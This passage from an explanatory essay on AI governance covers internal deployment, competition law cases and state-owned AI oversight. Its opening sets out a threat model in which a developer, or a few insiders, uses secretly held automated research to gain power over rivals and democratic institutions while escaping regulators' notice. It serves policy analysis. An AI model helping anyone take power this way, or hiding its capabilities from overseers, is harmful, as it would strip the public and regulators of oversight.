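Stix and colleagues feared that this lack of scrutiny would let a company gain enormous power unnoticed. In their scenario, automated research puts a developer far ahead, but because it puts nothing on sale, competitors don't respond and regulators don't know that they should. The company could then gain far more economic power than its rivals, and eventually enough to threaten democratic institutions. This might happen gradually, or a few people inside the company might use its system to take power suddenly.

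Secrecy would be easier to keep if the company no longer needed many employees. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work on serious safety risks, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent. Those protections wouldn't help if AI systems did nearly all the work and the few remaining employees agreed with each other.

This scenario is weakest at the step from a better model to power over other people. To turn its advantage into power, a company has to trade, sell products, hire lobbyists or break into computers, and other people would notice some of that. Its data centres are also hard to hide. But people who notice that a company is suddenly very rich still don't know what its model can do next, and if progress is fast enough, even a few months' delay in finding out could matter. The danger is much greater if automated research produces a sudden jump than if it brings steady gains.

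Wide release also has dangers. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that this makes it especially attractive to criminals. Selling it to everyone would let customers see its faults more clearly, but it would also make the model available to attackers. Selling access also spreads power less than it may seem to, because the developer keeps the parameters and can cut customers off, as Anthropic did within hours on June 12. Releasing the parameters would take away that control, but nobody could withdraw them if the model proved dangerous.

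Inspection avoids part of this dilemma because a government evaluator can test a model without giving it to the public or to rivals. But inspection requires trust. Companies fear that officials will leak their methods, and nearly every government would like a powerful hacking tool for itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle confidential information.

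### Could a court or a law force a developer to sell?

American competition law usually lets a dominant company refuse to sell, with a narrow exception. The best-known example is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell lift tickets to that rival even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court refused to extend that exception to the phone company Verizon, partly because Verizon had never sold the service in question to the public. The Court also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment.

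A developer that stops selling access looks more like the company in the Aspen case than one that never started. But it would be refusing everybody, and it could argue in its defence that it needed the chips or feared misuse. A court would be more suspicious if the developer cut off only its competitors.

European law makes a similar distinction. Under the 1998 *Bronner* judgment, a rival can normally demand access to a dominant company's facility only if it can't compete without that access. In February 2025 the EU's highest court relaxed this test for Android Auto, Google's software for cars, because Google had built the platform for other companies to use. The stricter test would still apply to a system built purely for in-house use. A developer that has never sold access is therefore harder to challenge in both the US and Europe, which gives it a small reason not to start.

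Competition cases are also slow. The US government sued AT&T in 1949 and settled in 1956, when the company agreed to license thousands of existing patents without charge, including those on the transistor. A developer with a lead of a few months would have won or lost its race long before such a case ended.

Congress could act faster by passing a law. Patel's proposal to require 90 days of public use before a model may help build its successor would discourage companies from withholding models without ordering them to sell. It would conflict with the MONITOR Act if officials were slow to approve a release, because the company would have to wait for approval before continuing its research. In 2026 the US government showed more interest in restricting access to powerful models than in forcing companies to provide it.

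### Would a state inspect itself?

If a government owned the leading system, many of these rules would no longer apply. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California generally can't regulate a federal agency without permission from Congress. Competition law would be little use, since the government that owned the system would also be responsible for bringing the case. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would work for the same administration that ran the system.

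American nuclear history suggests how AI oversight might go. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* mentions the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's on-site inspectors at nuclear facilities as a model for AI. But the commission oversees commercial power stations, while the Department of Energy mostly regulates its own weapons plants. Some of those plants contaminated soil and groundwater for decades. In 1988 Congress created an independent safety board for them, which can recommend changes to the Secretary of Energy but can't order any.

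A democratic government would still face elections, courts and a legislature that controls its money. How well those checks worked would depend on how much people outside the programme knew about it. Congress paid for the Manhattan Project knowing very little about it. A government that funded a secret AI system from taxes also wouldn't have to explain it to customers or investors.
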